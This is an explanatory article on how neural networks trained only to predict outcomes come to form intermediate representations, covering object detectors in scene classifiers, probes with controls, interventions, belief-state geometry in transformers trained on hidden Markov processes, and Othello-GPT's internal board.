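# Intermediate representations in predictive models: when learning to predict outcomes produces mid-level concepts

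## What the claim says and how it is tested

In machine learning, an intermediate representation is a pattern in a model's internal activity that stands for something between the raw input and the outcome the model predicts. A model can form such patterns without being trained to. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained a network on 2.4 million photographs, each with one of 205 scene labels such as bedroom, art gallery or bookstore. None of the labels named an object, but they found units in the trained network that responded to lamps, people and buildings.

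A network of this kind is a stack of layers, each made up of units. A unit takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes on a result, called its activation. Pixels enter at the bottom, and a score for each scene comes out at the top. The training loss is a number that measures how far those scores are from the correct label. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes all those changes at once, and repeats with the next batch of photographs. The loss depends only on the scores, so it doesn't specify what the layers in between should represent.

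To find out what each unit detected, Zhou and colleagues showed crowd workers the 60 image fragments that activated it most strongly and asked for a common theme. In a late layer of 256 units, 15 detected buildings, 9 detected people and 6 detected lamps, while 115 detected no object. The researchers also deleted objects from photographs one at a time, always choosing the one that mattered least to the network's score, until the network got the scene wrong. In bedroom photographs, the bed was among the last objects left in 87% of cases and the window in 21%.

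The number of units that detected an object correlated much more strongly with how often that object is the best single clue for telling one scene from the others (0.84) than with how common it is in photographs (0.54).

### The argument from prediction

Networks, then, seem to learn mid-level concepts because these concepts are useful. In *Throwing light on black boxes*, López-Rubio states explicitly that networks learn object categories because these are "useful as intermediate steps" towards the goal that the human trainer set. The general argument, which applies to any kind of outcome, is as follows.

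1. Outcomes depend on latent variables, quantities that shape the data but that nobody shows to the model. Whether a photograph carries the label "bedroom" depends on the furniture, and on no pixel in particular.
2. Computing such a variable once and reusing it is cheaper than memorising all the input patterns that go with each outcome.
3. Training favours whatever lowers the loss, and a model of limited size can lower it further with the cheaper computation.
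4. So a model that predicts the outcome well should contain the variable.

*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) formalizes the premise about latent variables. It assumes that latent variables z are drawn from some distribution and that an invertible function ψ then produces the visible data, x = ψ(z). A model learns this process by approximately inverting ψ to recover z from x. Invertibility is a strong assumption, since a photograph, for example, doesn't show objects hidden behind other objects, but it lets the paper define precisely what the model should learn.

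A toy circuit from Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, shows why reusing a computation can take less storage than memorising every case. The circuit has four inputs, each 0 or 1. One gate outputs 1 if the first two bits are equal, and another does the same for the last two. A final gate outputs 1 if the outputs of those two gates are equal. Memorising every case takes a table of 16 rows, while the circuit uses one four-row table three times, which is only a small saving. With 20 bits, memorising takes 1,048,576 rows, while the circuit uses the same four-row table 19 times.

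Real networks show some sign of this economy. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied another scene classifier and found that units that mattered to many scene classes matched nameable concepts better than units that mattered to one class or none.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and at the time its chief scientist, made the best-known version of the argument. It concerns language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He argued that to compress the statistics of what people write, a model has to capture whatever in the world produces those statistics, including people's thoughts, feelings and ideas. In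 Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), he acknowledged that the training target is a stand-in for understanding, saying "We say we want understanding, but we can optimize prediction".

Ilya Sutskever's favourite illustration comes from a conversation with NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, which took place the day after GPT-4 launched, according to NVIDIA's *AI Opener*. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever imagines a detective novel whose last page breaks off just before the murderer's name. A reader has to have followed the plot to predict the name.

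Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, quote Sutskever's remark to Patel and call intuitions of this type "natural, but not formal". The detective novel example is informal about how accurate the prediction must be. Predicting the name perfectly might well require following the clues, but a model could do better than chance by naming a helpful minor character who gets more pages than the role seems to need.

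### Where the argument is weak

Training rewards any representation that helps predict the outcome. The expected variable, the intermediate quantity people already use to explain the outcome, is one of several that could help, and the argument includes no reason to expect the model to learn it instead of the others.

The four-bit circuit gives the same output on all 16 inputs if the first bit is paired with the third and the second with the fourth, with everything else unchanged. A network that learned this pairing would have exactly as low a loss without ever computing either of the original gates. Someone who looked for those gates because they were in the diagram would report that the network had failed to learn the structure of the problem.

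Photographs leave even more freedom in which intermediate representation a network can learn. Zhou and colleagues list several codes other than objects that could have served for scenes, including textures and the overall layout of the image. They could not rule out that their 115 non-object units carried one of these. López-Rubio notes that some other network designs learn to recognise or generate scenes without forming high-level object categories. A shortcut variable is a different quantity from the expected one that predicts the outcome well enough on the training data to make the expected one unnecessary. For example, a network that recognised bookstores by rows of thin vertical stripes would be using a shortcut variable.

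Much of the disagreement about these findings comes from the word "emerge", which conflates three questions. The first is whether the best possible prediction needs the variable. This depends on the data, and for artificial data one can work out the answer on paper. The second is whether training can find the variable, which depends on the architecture, the number of examples and the behaviour of gradient descent. Training can fail to find a variable even when the best prediction needs it. The third is whether a particular trained network uses the variable.

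Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that a lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from the list of moves without containing a model of the game. They also describe the reverse case, in which a network's internal activity has two parts. One part carries the variable perfectly, but the output depends only on the other.

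Li and colleagues add two conditions to exclude trivial cases. A variable counts as learned only if no equally simple method could have read it directly from the input. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain rough information about social and geographical facts, so finding such facts inside a language model does not by itself show that the model derived them. A variable counts as emergent only if it cannot be read directly from the output, which rules out sentiment in a network trained to rate the sentiment of reviews. The board position that results from a list of Othello moves is a more promising candidate under both conditions.

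Bau and colleagues had a related worry that a list of hundreds of scene names might implicitly encode distinctions between objects. They therefore examined a network that learned from unlabelled photographs to generate pictures of kitchens. One of its middle layers had 19 units specific to objects and 41 specific to parts of objects.

### Three tests, and what each can miss

A probe is a small, separate predictor. Researchers run many inputs through the trained model, record the activations at some layer, and train the probe to predict the expected variable from them. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations at that layer contain information about the variable.

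However, the probe may be computing the concept itself rather than reading it from the activations. If the activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently powerful probe can work out anything that the input determines. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how serious this problem can be. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model of the time, and then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task in which every word in the vocabulary had a random tag. ELMo could not represent the random tags, so a probe could score well only by memorising them.

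| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes score about equally well on the real task. However, the control shows that the more powerful probe could have scored nearly as high on meaningless labels, so its 97.3% is poor evidence about ELMo. Researchers still use such controls. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports its probes' margins over control probes.

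*Excess Separability* (2026) notes that when a linear probe fails to find a property, this is only weak evidence that the property is absent, because it shows only that the property is not linearly readable at that layer. Whether a probe succeeds or fails, its result does not show whether the model uses the property.

To test whether a network uses an intermediate variable, researchers must change the internal activity and see whether the output changes as the variable would require. Bau and colleagues did this in a scene classifier by forcing chosen units to output zero. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Silencing those four, out of 512 in the layer, cut the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Silencing the top twenty cut it to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%, but barely changed accuracy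 over all 365 scene classes. Keeping only those twenty and silencing the other 492 left ski-resort accuracy at 77.7%. These results are strong evidence that the network uses its snow detector to recognize ski resorts.

Interventions can also give misleading results. Average accuracy can hide a unit's effect. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), removing one unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on one class fell sharply. Li and colleagues warn that in transformers, the design behind most language models, several layers may read and write the same variable, so an edit at one layer can fail even though the variable matters. Setting a unit to zero may also put the network in a state that no real input produces. A less disruptive method, the interchange intervention, gives the unit the value it would have on another input.

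Test results also depend on which internal pattern counts as the variable. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit that computes the four-bit answer in a single step and copies it to the output, with no separate gate for the last two bits. Yet a one-to-one relabelling of its internal variables turns it into the original circuit, including the missing gate, and interventions on the relabelled variables have the expected effects. If the mapping between activity and concepts is flexible enough, a researcher can find representations nearly anywhere. Researchers usually guard against this by requiring the mapping to be simple, though how simple is a judgement call.

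Transfer tests apply the model, or part of it, to a task it was not trained on. Bau and colleagues found a unit in their scene classifier that responded to airplanes, and they tested it on ImageNet, a separate collection of images with object labels. A threshold on the unit's activation alone distinguished airliners and warplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Such a success shows that the activity is useful beyond its original task, but it falls slightly short of showing what the activity represents, because a unit that responded to runways and open sky would also detect many airplanes. The doubt is larger when the new task involves further training, because that training may create the variable.

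All three tests usually start from a variable that somebody already had in mind. Sparse autoencoders try to do without one. They address a practical nuisance, that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so that reading units one by one gives a muddle. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes the activations h of one layer, rewrites them as a much longer list of features f, nearly all of them zero for any given input, and rebuilds h from the list. A common form of its loss is

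‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁,

where ĥ is the rebuilt version. The first term punishes errors in rebuilding, and the second punishes having many active features, with λ setting the balance. Researchers can then look at the inputs that activate each feature and ask what they share.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that by mid-2024 the method worked on models with billions of weights. They also list its problems: some features never activate, some duplicate each other, one concept may split across several features, and a second run from a different random start can yield a different list of features. Even an obvious interpretation of a feature is therefore a hypothesis about the model, and it needs to be tested by intervention as much as a probe result does.

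### The gap between input and outcome

Whether training can find an intermediate variable depends heavily on the gap between input and outcome. Here, "gap" means both how many steps of recombination separate the input from the outcome and how little any small part of the input reveals about the outcome.

Two circuits of the same depth show why both parts matter. In the first, the input is again four random bits, and the outcome is 1 if the first two bits are both 1 or the last two are both 1. This happens for 7 of the 16 possible inputs. The first bit alone helps predict the outcome, which is 1 in five of the eight cases where that bit is 1 and in two of the eight where it is 0. A partial detector for "the first two bits are both 1" lowers the loss a little and a better one lowers it more, so gradient descent can improve the detector step by step.

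The circuit of equal pairs also has two steps, but its outcome is 1 exactly when the number of ones is even, a rule known as parity. Knowing even three of the four bits doesn't help predict the outcome, because it still depends on the fourth, so a guess is right half the time. A model that had built the gate for the first two bits, which is a correct intermediate variable, would predict no better than before until it also had information about the last two.

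Scene recognition is much closer to the easy circuit. A bed makes "bedroom" much more likely, even before the network can detect the lamp.

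## Hidden Markov processes: what the best predictor must keep track of

For some artificial data, we can work out exactly what an ideal predictor would have to represent, which nobody can do for scene labels. Hidden Markov models are the best-studied source of such data. A hidden Markov model has a fixed set of states. At each step it emits a symbol and then moves to another state or stays where it is, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the symbols but not the states.

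Shai and colleagues introduce the subject with a three-state machine. In state S0 it emits 0 and moves to S1. In S1 it emits 1 and moves to SR. In SR it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and moves back to S0. The output therefore repeats the pattern 0, 1, random. Someone who starts watching partway through has to infer the machine's current state from the symbols.

The best anyone can do is to keep a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far, and to update it by Bayes' rule. For each hidden state, the observer multiplies its current probability by the chance that this state would emit the symbol just seen, and passes the product on to the state that comes next. Dividing by the total makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In matrix form, let η be the row of current probabilities, and let T_x be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the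 probability that the machine, starting in state i, emits x and moves to state j. The new belief is

η′ = ηT_x / (ηT_x **1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator is the sum of the entries above it.

Suppose the observer starts by assigning probability 1/3 to each state and sees a 1. S0 cannot have emitted it. S1 would certainly have emitted it, so its 1/3 passes to SR. SR would have emitted it half the time, so 1/6 passes to S0. Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives 2/3 for SR and 1/3 for S0. If a 0 follows, S0 passes its whole 1/3 to S1, and SR passes half of its 2/3 to S0, so after "10" the observer assigns probability 1/2 each to S0 and S1. After "01", the observer knows the machine is in SR, because the 0 leaves it in S1 or S0, and of those two only S1 can emit a 1.

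| Symbols seen | S0 | S1 | SR | Chance that the next symbol is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

### Which histories a predictor can merge

The next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in all three rows, but the difference between "10" and "01" matters for predicting later symbols. If the next symbol is 0, "10" becomes "100", which is always followed by 1, while "01" becomes "010", which is always followed by 0. A predictor that had merged the two histories would have to guess a symbol that it could otherwise have predicted with certainty.

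This holds in general because the probability of a longer future is a product of next-symbol probabilities. For example, the probability that "01" follows a history h is P(0 | h) × P(1 | h0). If a future is more likely after one history than after another, at least one of these factors must differ, so the best next-symbol predictions will differ at some point in that future.

Computational mechanics, a theory of how much structure prediction requires, turns this into a definition. In the notation of *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026), slightly simplified, two histories are equivalent when

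P(future | h) = P(future | h′),

where "future" covers all later symbols. The groups of equivalent histories are the causal states of the process. In the three-state example, "00" and "100" both imply that the machine is in S1, so a predictor can forget which of the two it saw. The causal states are minimal sufficient statistics for prediction, meaning that they retain everything in the past that bears on the future, and no coarser grouping does. Adding the transitions between them gives what *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts* (2025) calls the process's ε-machine. This is the smallest model of the process in which the current state and the next symbol always determine the next state.

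The definition narrows down what to look for inside a network. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences, so a network cannot recover the particular one a researcher used. However, all those models imply the same distribution over futures, and that distribution defines the causal states. The theory therefore specifies what information an ideal predictor keeps but not the form it takes, and a network could in principle store that information in a code that no simple probe can read.

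The argument applies directly to recurrent networks, which carry a single internal state from one symbol to the next and cannot recover anything they drop from it. A transformer, however, has access to the whole history at every step, so it could discard the difference between "10" and "01" and recompute it later. Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious" and treat it as a hypothesis to test.

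### Reading beliefs from a trained transformer

The main experiment used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three matching symbols, A, B and C. At each step the state stays the same with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The new state then emits its own symbol 85% of the time and each of the other symbols 7.5% of the time, so no symbol reveals the state with certainty. After a single A, an observer who began with equal probabilities assigns 85% to the first state. If a B follows, the probabilities become about 36% for the first state, 59% for the second and 5% for the third. Seeing B and then A instead swaps the first two probabilities.

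Three states are enough to generate the data, but predicting it perfectly requires infinitely many different beliefs. Each belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so we can plot it as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each letter maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted triangle nearer to one corner. Applying the three maps repeatedly produces copies within copies, and the set of possible beliefs forms a fractal.

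Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, with four layers and a context of ten letters, to predict the next letter. They trained it for a million steps on batches of 64 new sequences. For every possible input, they then recorded the activations a at the end of the residual stream, which is a list of 64 numbers at each position that every layer reads and adds to. They also calculated the exact belief state b for each input with Bayes' rule, and used linear regression to find the weights W and constants c that made Wa + c as close as possible to b. Although the network's training did not include belief states, the regression found a plane within the 64 dimensions on which the activations formed the predicted fractal. The mean squared error was 0.0004.

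A regression on 64 numbers might be able to produce any shape, so the researchers ran controls. They fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and found that it worked about as well on the other 80%. They also shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which kept the fractal as the target but broke its connection with the histories. The regression then mapped every input to the centre of the triangle. In checkpoints from training, the fractal sharpened gradually as the prediction loss fell.

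Mess3 is a fairly easy case. Given its transition probabilities, the chance that the next letter is A is 0.114 + 0.659 × (the belief in the first state), and the same formula holds for each of the other letters and its corresponding state. The three beliefs therefore contain the same information as the three next-letter probabilities, and a network that outputs good predictions must have that information in its last layer. The beliefs in Mess3 don't meet Li and colleagues' condition for emergence, because one can read them directly from the output.

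A second process meets that condition. It emits two random bits and then a bit that is 1 if the two differ, and repeats. It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which imply the same next-bit probabilities. The regression failed on each layer alone, including the final one, but worked on the activations of all layers together. Distances between the beliefs it recovered closely matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-bit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The transformer had therefore kept information about the future that its next prediction did not require. This is a looser test than the one on Mess3, because a regression on all layers has several times as many numbers to draw on. It makes sense that the final layer lacks the full belief, since only the next bit matters by that point.

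Even here, the beliefs did not have to take a linear form. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer for the same process, with weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand, that predicts perfectly although its belief states are not linearly readable. The linear readability that gradient descent produced is therefore a finding about training and does not follow from the theory of optimal prediction.

### From the ideal predictor to the trained one

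The original experiments showed that beliefs could be read from the network's activations, but Shai and colleagues said they had not tested whether the network used them. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this on the same pre-trained Mess3 network. They edited the activations so that the probe would read a different belief, then checked whether the network's output changed to the correct probabilities for that belief.

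With ordinary linear regression, the method of the original paper, it did not. The probe read beliefs almost perfectly, but edits along its directions barely changed the output. The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. Along any one principal direction of the activations, the weight is

w = c / (v + λ/n),

where c is the covariance between the activations and the belief, v is the variance of the activations along that direction and n is the number of examples. Ordinary regression sets λ to zero. If the activations hardly vary along some direction, v is tiny, and even a trace of covariance earns an enormous weight. The probe then relies on faint signals that the rest of the network ignores. Ridge regression uses a positive λ, which keeps those weights small.

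A ridge probe read the beliefs with a mean squared error about forty times the ordinary probe's (0.0040 compared with 0.00009). But edits along the ridge probe's directions left an error of only 0.0020 in the network's output, compared with 0.214 for edits along the ordinary probe's. A method that searches directly for effective edits did only slightly better (0.0019), and the plane it found was almost perpendicular to the ordinary probe's. So the beliefs do affect the output, but the probe that read them most accurately found the wrong directions for editing them. Emneby and colleagues made their edits just before the output, where belief and prediction are nearly interchangeable in Mess3, so the test doesn't show whether the network works out each new belief from an earlier one.

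A transformer probably can't carry out this update in the way the formula suggests, because Bayes' rule updates the previous belief one symbol at a time, whereas a transformer layer processes all positions at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found evidence that attention, which combines information from different positions, carries out a constrained, parallel version of the update. When they rewrote the equations of optimal prediction to include this constraint, they could predict the attention patterns and the geometry of the resulting activations in detail.

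More training doesn't remove the discrepancy. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for ten times as long as the original. The excess prediction loss and the error of the belief probe both fell smoothly, each roughly as a power of the number of steps. He then trained one transformer for 100 million steps. Its probe error stopped falling somewhere past 10 million steps, then rose and began to level off. A transformer of finite size cannot compute the exact Bayesian belief, so Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network passed close to the ideal representation before settling on a nearby one that it could compute. He also notes that the loss and the probe error are only correlated, and that better beliefs may not have caused the better predictions.

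In this simple setting, the ideal predictor describes the trained network well, with a small error that depends on the architecture. But Mess3 has only three states. Shai and colleagues point out that for natural language or a realistic board game, the full belief state would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a transformer would have to compress it.

### Several hidden parts at once

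One way to compress a belief is to split it into parts. Suppose the data depend on five hidden machines that run side by side, each with three states. There are 3⁵ = 243 combinations of states, so a belief about all of them takes 242 numbers, since the probabilities must sum to 1. If the machines are independent, an observer can instead keep a separate belief about each machine. Each of these takes two numbers, for a total of 10.

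Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, work out when the split loses nothing. The condition is conditional independence: given the token that the observer sees, each part must evolve independently of the others. In symbols, the table T_x for the whole process has to be a product of tables for the parts,

T_x = T_x¹ ⊗ T_x² ⊗ … ⊗ T_xᴺ,

where ⊗ multiplies every entry of one table by every entry of the next. If separate beliefs describe the observer's knowledge before a token, they still describe it completely afterwards. The condition even allows one part to influence another, as long as the influence works through what the parts emit.

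One experiment tested whether transformers make use of this by running three Mess3 processes alongside two others, each of which also needs two numbers to track. It merged the five outputs at each step into a single token, one of 432. The transformer received only the token's number, so nothing in the input indicated that token 347, say, combined five separate symbols. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in its activations. Separate beliefs would need 10 by the same measure, and a joint belief 135. The main network's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, which might have forced a more compact representation, but networks with 480 dimensions gave similar results. The belief about each process had its own subspace, and these subspaces were nearly perpendicular.

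In the more telling experiment, the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones, so that splitting the belief into separate parts made predictions less accurate. A token that looks implausible for one part has probably been replaced, so it reveals less about the other four as well. An ideal predictor would keep track of the resulting correlations between parts. Yet at every noise level the transformers compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they later expanded into further dimensions and recovered some of the lost accuracy. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers are biased towards representing the parts separately, even when this makes their predictions less accurate. Recurrent networks showed a similar but less consistent tendency.

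If a model tracks hidden parts separately, we should be able to find its belief about one variable even when the data depends on a great many. Jerpelea (2026) tested this in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*. He had an existing language model write 400,000 short documents, and at every token he shifted its activations along one of eight unrelated sparse-autoencoder features. The hidden variable was which of the eight features was active. He arranged the eight states in a ring. At each token, the variable had a 95% chance of staying in the same state and otherwise moved to one of the two neighbouring states. He then trained a new model with 110 million weights on the documents alone.

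A ridge probe on this model's best layer predicted an ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. It picked the correct state 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer. To test how much of this is belief updating, Jerpelea trained a control model on text in which the hidden variable could jump to any of the other seven states. On the ring documents, the control reached an R² of 0.41. Most of the score therefore seems to come from recognising which feature has influenced the recent text, and only about 0.08 from learning how the variable moves. Before the first move in each document, when learning the movement pattern gives no advantage, the two models did equally well.

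The models differed more clearly in how they arranged the eight states. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state, using only text from before the first move so that traces of a neighbouring state could not create a ring by accident. Of the 2,520 possible ring orders, the true one fitted the main model's averages best, but it ranked somewhere in the middle for the control models. The ring was a minor feature of the activations, but the main model had learned it from a variable that supplied only slight evidence per token.

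### How the task shapes what the model stores

In all these experiments, the model predicts the next token in a long sequence, and an ideal predictor must retain certain information about the sequence to do this. In other tasks, a model can predict perfectly with or without an orderly internal representation of the data, and whether it forms one depends on exactly what it has to predict.

In *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, Ratzon and Barak (2025) studied this with a very simple task. There are S places along a line. The network receives the current place s and a move a, and must output the new place, s + a. The moves range from −A to A, and Ratzon and Barak call A the prediction horizon. Each place and each move has its own input unit, so place 5 is no more similar to place 6 than to place 60. The network is expected to represent position along the line,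 which it can learn only from the results of moves.

The network was linear and several layers deep. With short moves, it learned to predict every result correctly, but the activations in its last hidden layer showed no order. When the longest move was half the length of the line, those activations formed a line, in the same order as the places. The longest move needed for this grew in proportion to the number of places. The ordered solution would also have worked for short moves, since a network that handles long moves also handles short ones.

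The explanation that Ratzon and Barak offer has two parts. Earlier mathematical work implies that training pushes deep linear networks towards solutions that use few independent directions. The horizon determines whether a solution with few directions is close at hand. To measure this, the authors looked at the best linear predictor of the new place and estimated how many directions it effectively uses. For places arranged in a ring, where they could derive a formula, one estimate is

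S³ / [(2A + 1)(S² + 2AS + S − 4A² − 4A − 1)].

With 100 places, this gives about 32 directions when moves are at most 1 step long, 4 when they are at most 10, and 1.6 when they are at most 25. As the horizon grows, a few directions carry most of the useful information, and on the line the leading one amounts to adding the move to the position. A network biased toward using few directions then ends up representing position.

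Ratzon and Barak could not prove the corresponding result for the line, and their theory covers only linear networks. A longer horizon also means more combinations of place and move to learn, which makes them harder to memorise, so distance is not the only thing that changes. But they saw the same pattern in nonlinear networks and in several other tasks. In one, a network received an image of a handwritten digit and a number to add, and had to generate an image of the sum. With larger numbers to add, its internal code became simpler, and it did better on combinations it had not seen in training. In one type of network, though, the code was simplest at a horizon of about half the line and became more complicated beyond that.

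Training a network to predict many different outcomes has a similar effect. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) started with five latent variables, which could stand for properties of a berry such as its colour and shape. They scrambled these variables into an input with roughly 190 effective dimensions, in which only about 4% of units were active at a time. A network then had to answer several yes-or-no questions about each input. Each question split the five-dimensional latent space in two with a random flat boundary.

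They wanted to know whether the network would give each latent variable its own independent direction. An ordinary probe cannot settle this, because it can also decode variables from a representation that mixes them together. So they trained a classifier on the activations using examples from only one half of the latent space, and tested it on the other half. If color has its own direction, for example, a classifier trained to tell red from blue on round berries should also work on long ones. Networks trained on one or two yes-or-no questions failed this test, but with eight questions the classifiers were more than 90% correct in the new half. With nine, a stricter test that required recovering a latent variable's value, and not only its sign, reached an R² of 0.8, although none of the yes-or-no answers contained those values directly.

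Johnston and Fusi explain this by counting dimensions. The answers to P such questions about D latent variables vary in roughly min(P, D) dimensions, however many units the network has. Training strengthens activity that helps produce the answers, so once P exceeds D, that activity has about as many dimensions as there are latent variables. The explanation depends on the answers following the latent variables. When the researchers divided the space into a grid of boxes and gave each box a random answer, the questions had little in common, and the networks did not recover the variables. But a network that had to answer 15 of the original questions and 45 random ones still largely recovered the variables.

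A later theorem makes part of this exact. Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025), in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, consider a network with one hidden layer and the training loss

Σ‖y − W₂φ(W₁x + b)‖² + λ₁(‖W₁‖² + ‖b‖²) + λ₂‖W₂‖²,

where the sum runs over the training examples, x is the input, y is the list of correct answers and φ is the hidden units' response function. The last terms penalise large weights. The theorem states that wherever this loss is at its lowest possible value, changing one latent variable shifts the hidden activity in the same direction, whatever the values of the others. The penalty on weights does the selecting here, since a tangled hidden layer could give equally correct answers.

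The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The latent variables take only two values, and every combination of them is equally common in the training data. The inputs must be uncorrelated across combinations or already resemble the answers to some degree. With the standard response function, which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, the hidden layer needs at least two units per variable. The theorem describes the lowest points of the loss but does not prove that gradient descent reaches them, although gradient descent did so in simulations by Wang and colleagues. For networks with more layers, they prove only that such a solution is a local minimum, so small changes to the weights increase the loss, but a very different solution might have a lower loss.

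For intermediate representations, the theorem's most important assumption is that the training targets are the latent variables themselves. The theorem therefore explains why a network arranges variables so neatly when every one of them is a training target, but it does not cover variables that are never targets, such as the object in a scene or the hidden state of a Markov process.

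## Othello moves and taxi routes: recovering a board and a street map

A model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello is never trained to output the board position, so if it learns to represent the board internally, it must be because the board helps prediction. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with two discs of each colour on the four centre squares. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour, and every trapped disc changes colour.

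Black can open at C5, for example. This traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and a black disc on E5, so D5 turns black. If White replies at C6, D5 turns white again, because it lies on a diagonal between C6 and White's disc on E4. If White replies at C4, D5 stays black. The game record lists only the squares where players place discs, so D5 never appears in it, yet the colour of D5 affects which later moves are legal.

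The rules of Othello determine which discs each move flips, so an observer who has seen every move knows the exact board. The belief state of an ideal predictor is therefore just the board and whose turn it is.

### From a list of moves to a board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next square played from the list of squares played so far. The training data was 20 million games of random legal moves. Each of the 60 playable squares had its own token, and nothing in the input indicated that C5 is next to D5. The model has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers.

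On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether the model had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened at C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong in every layer, only slightly better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network of the same design. The error rate for probes with one hidden layer fell to 1.7% in the seventh layer, compared with 26.2% for the untrained network.

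*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a nonlinear probe might compute the board from the moves itself, rather than read a board the network has already computed. The untrained network partly controls for this, because its activations also carry some information about the moves, and the same kind of probe could not recover the board from them. But training might have made the moves easier for the probe to read without making the network represent the board.

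The interventions are better evidence. Li and colleagues picked a position, changed one square of it on paper, say from white to black, and then adjusted the activations x until the probe read the altered board B′:

x′ ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x,

where p(x) is the probe's reading, L measures how far that reading is from B′, and α sets the size of each step. This is gradient descent on the activations, with the model's weights left alone. The researchers repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers could otherwise restore the original square from information that the first edit had not reached.

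An error was either an illegal move among the model's top N predictions or a legal move missing from them, where N was the number of legal moves on the altered board. The average was 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it. In a second set of 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, and the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The model cannot have memorised what follows an impossible position, so its predictions must depend on the states of individual squares.

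### Why "mine" and "yours" worked better than black and white

The linear probes had failed because of their labels. With discs labelled black or white, a linear probe classified about 75% of squares correctly and a nonlinear one 98.7%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A linear probe on the same model then classified 99.6% of squares correctly.

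The labels matter because a linear probe can only add up weighted inputs, while a disc's colour depends on a product. Let m be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black when m × t is +1 and white when it is −1. No weighted sum of m and t has the same sign as their product in all four cases, so if the network stores m and t separately, a linear probe cannot recover the colour, although a nonlinear one can. The 75% score is roughly what a probe would get by recognising the empty squares, which make up slightly more than half the total, and guessing the colour of the rest.

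The labels "mine" and "yours" also suit the task because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players. I can play on an empty square if a straight line from it runs through one or more of your pieces to one of mine. With "black" and "white", a network would need two versions of this rule. Nanda and colleagues found that some attention heads (the separate units within each layer's attention) draw only on every other move, and therefore only on one player's moves.

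People who watch a game see black and white discs, so colour was the natural variable to look for. The model contained the same information in a different form, so a researcher who had tried only linear probes for colour would have concluded that it did not represent the board. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

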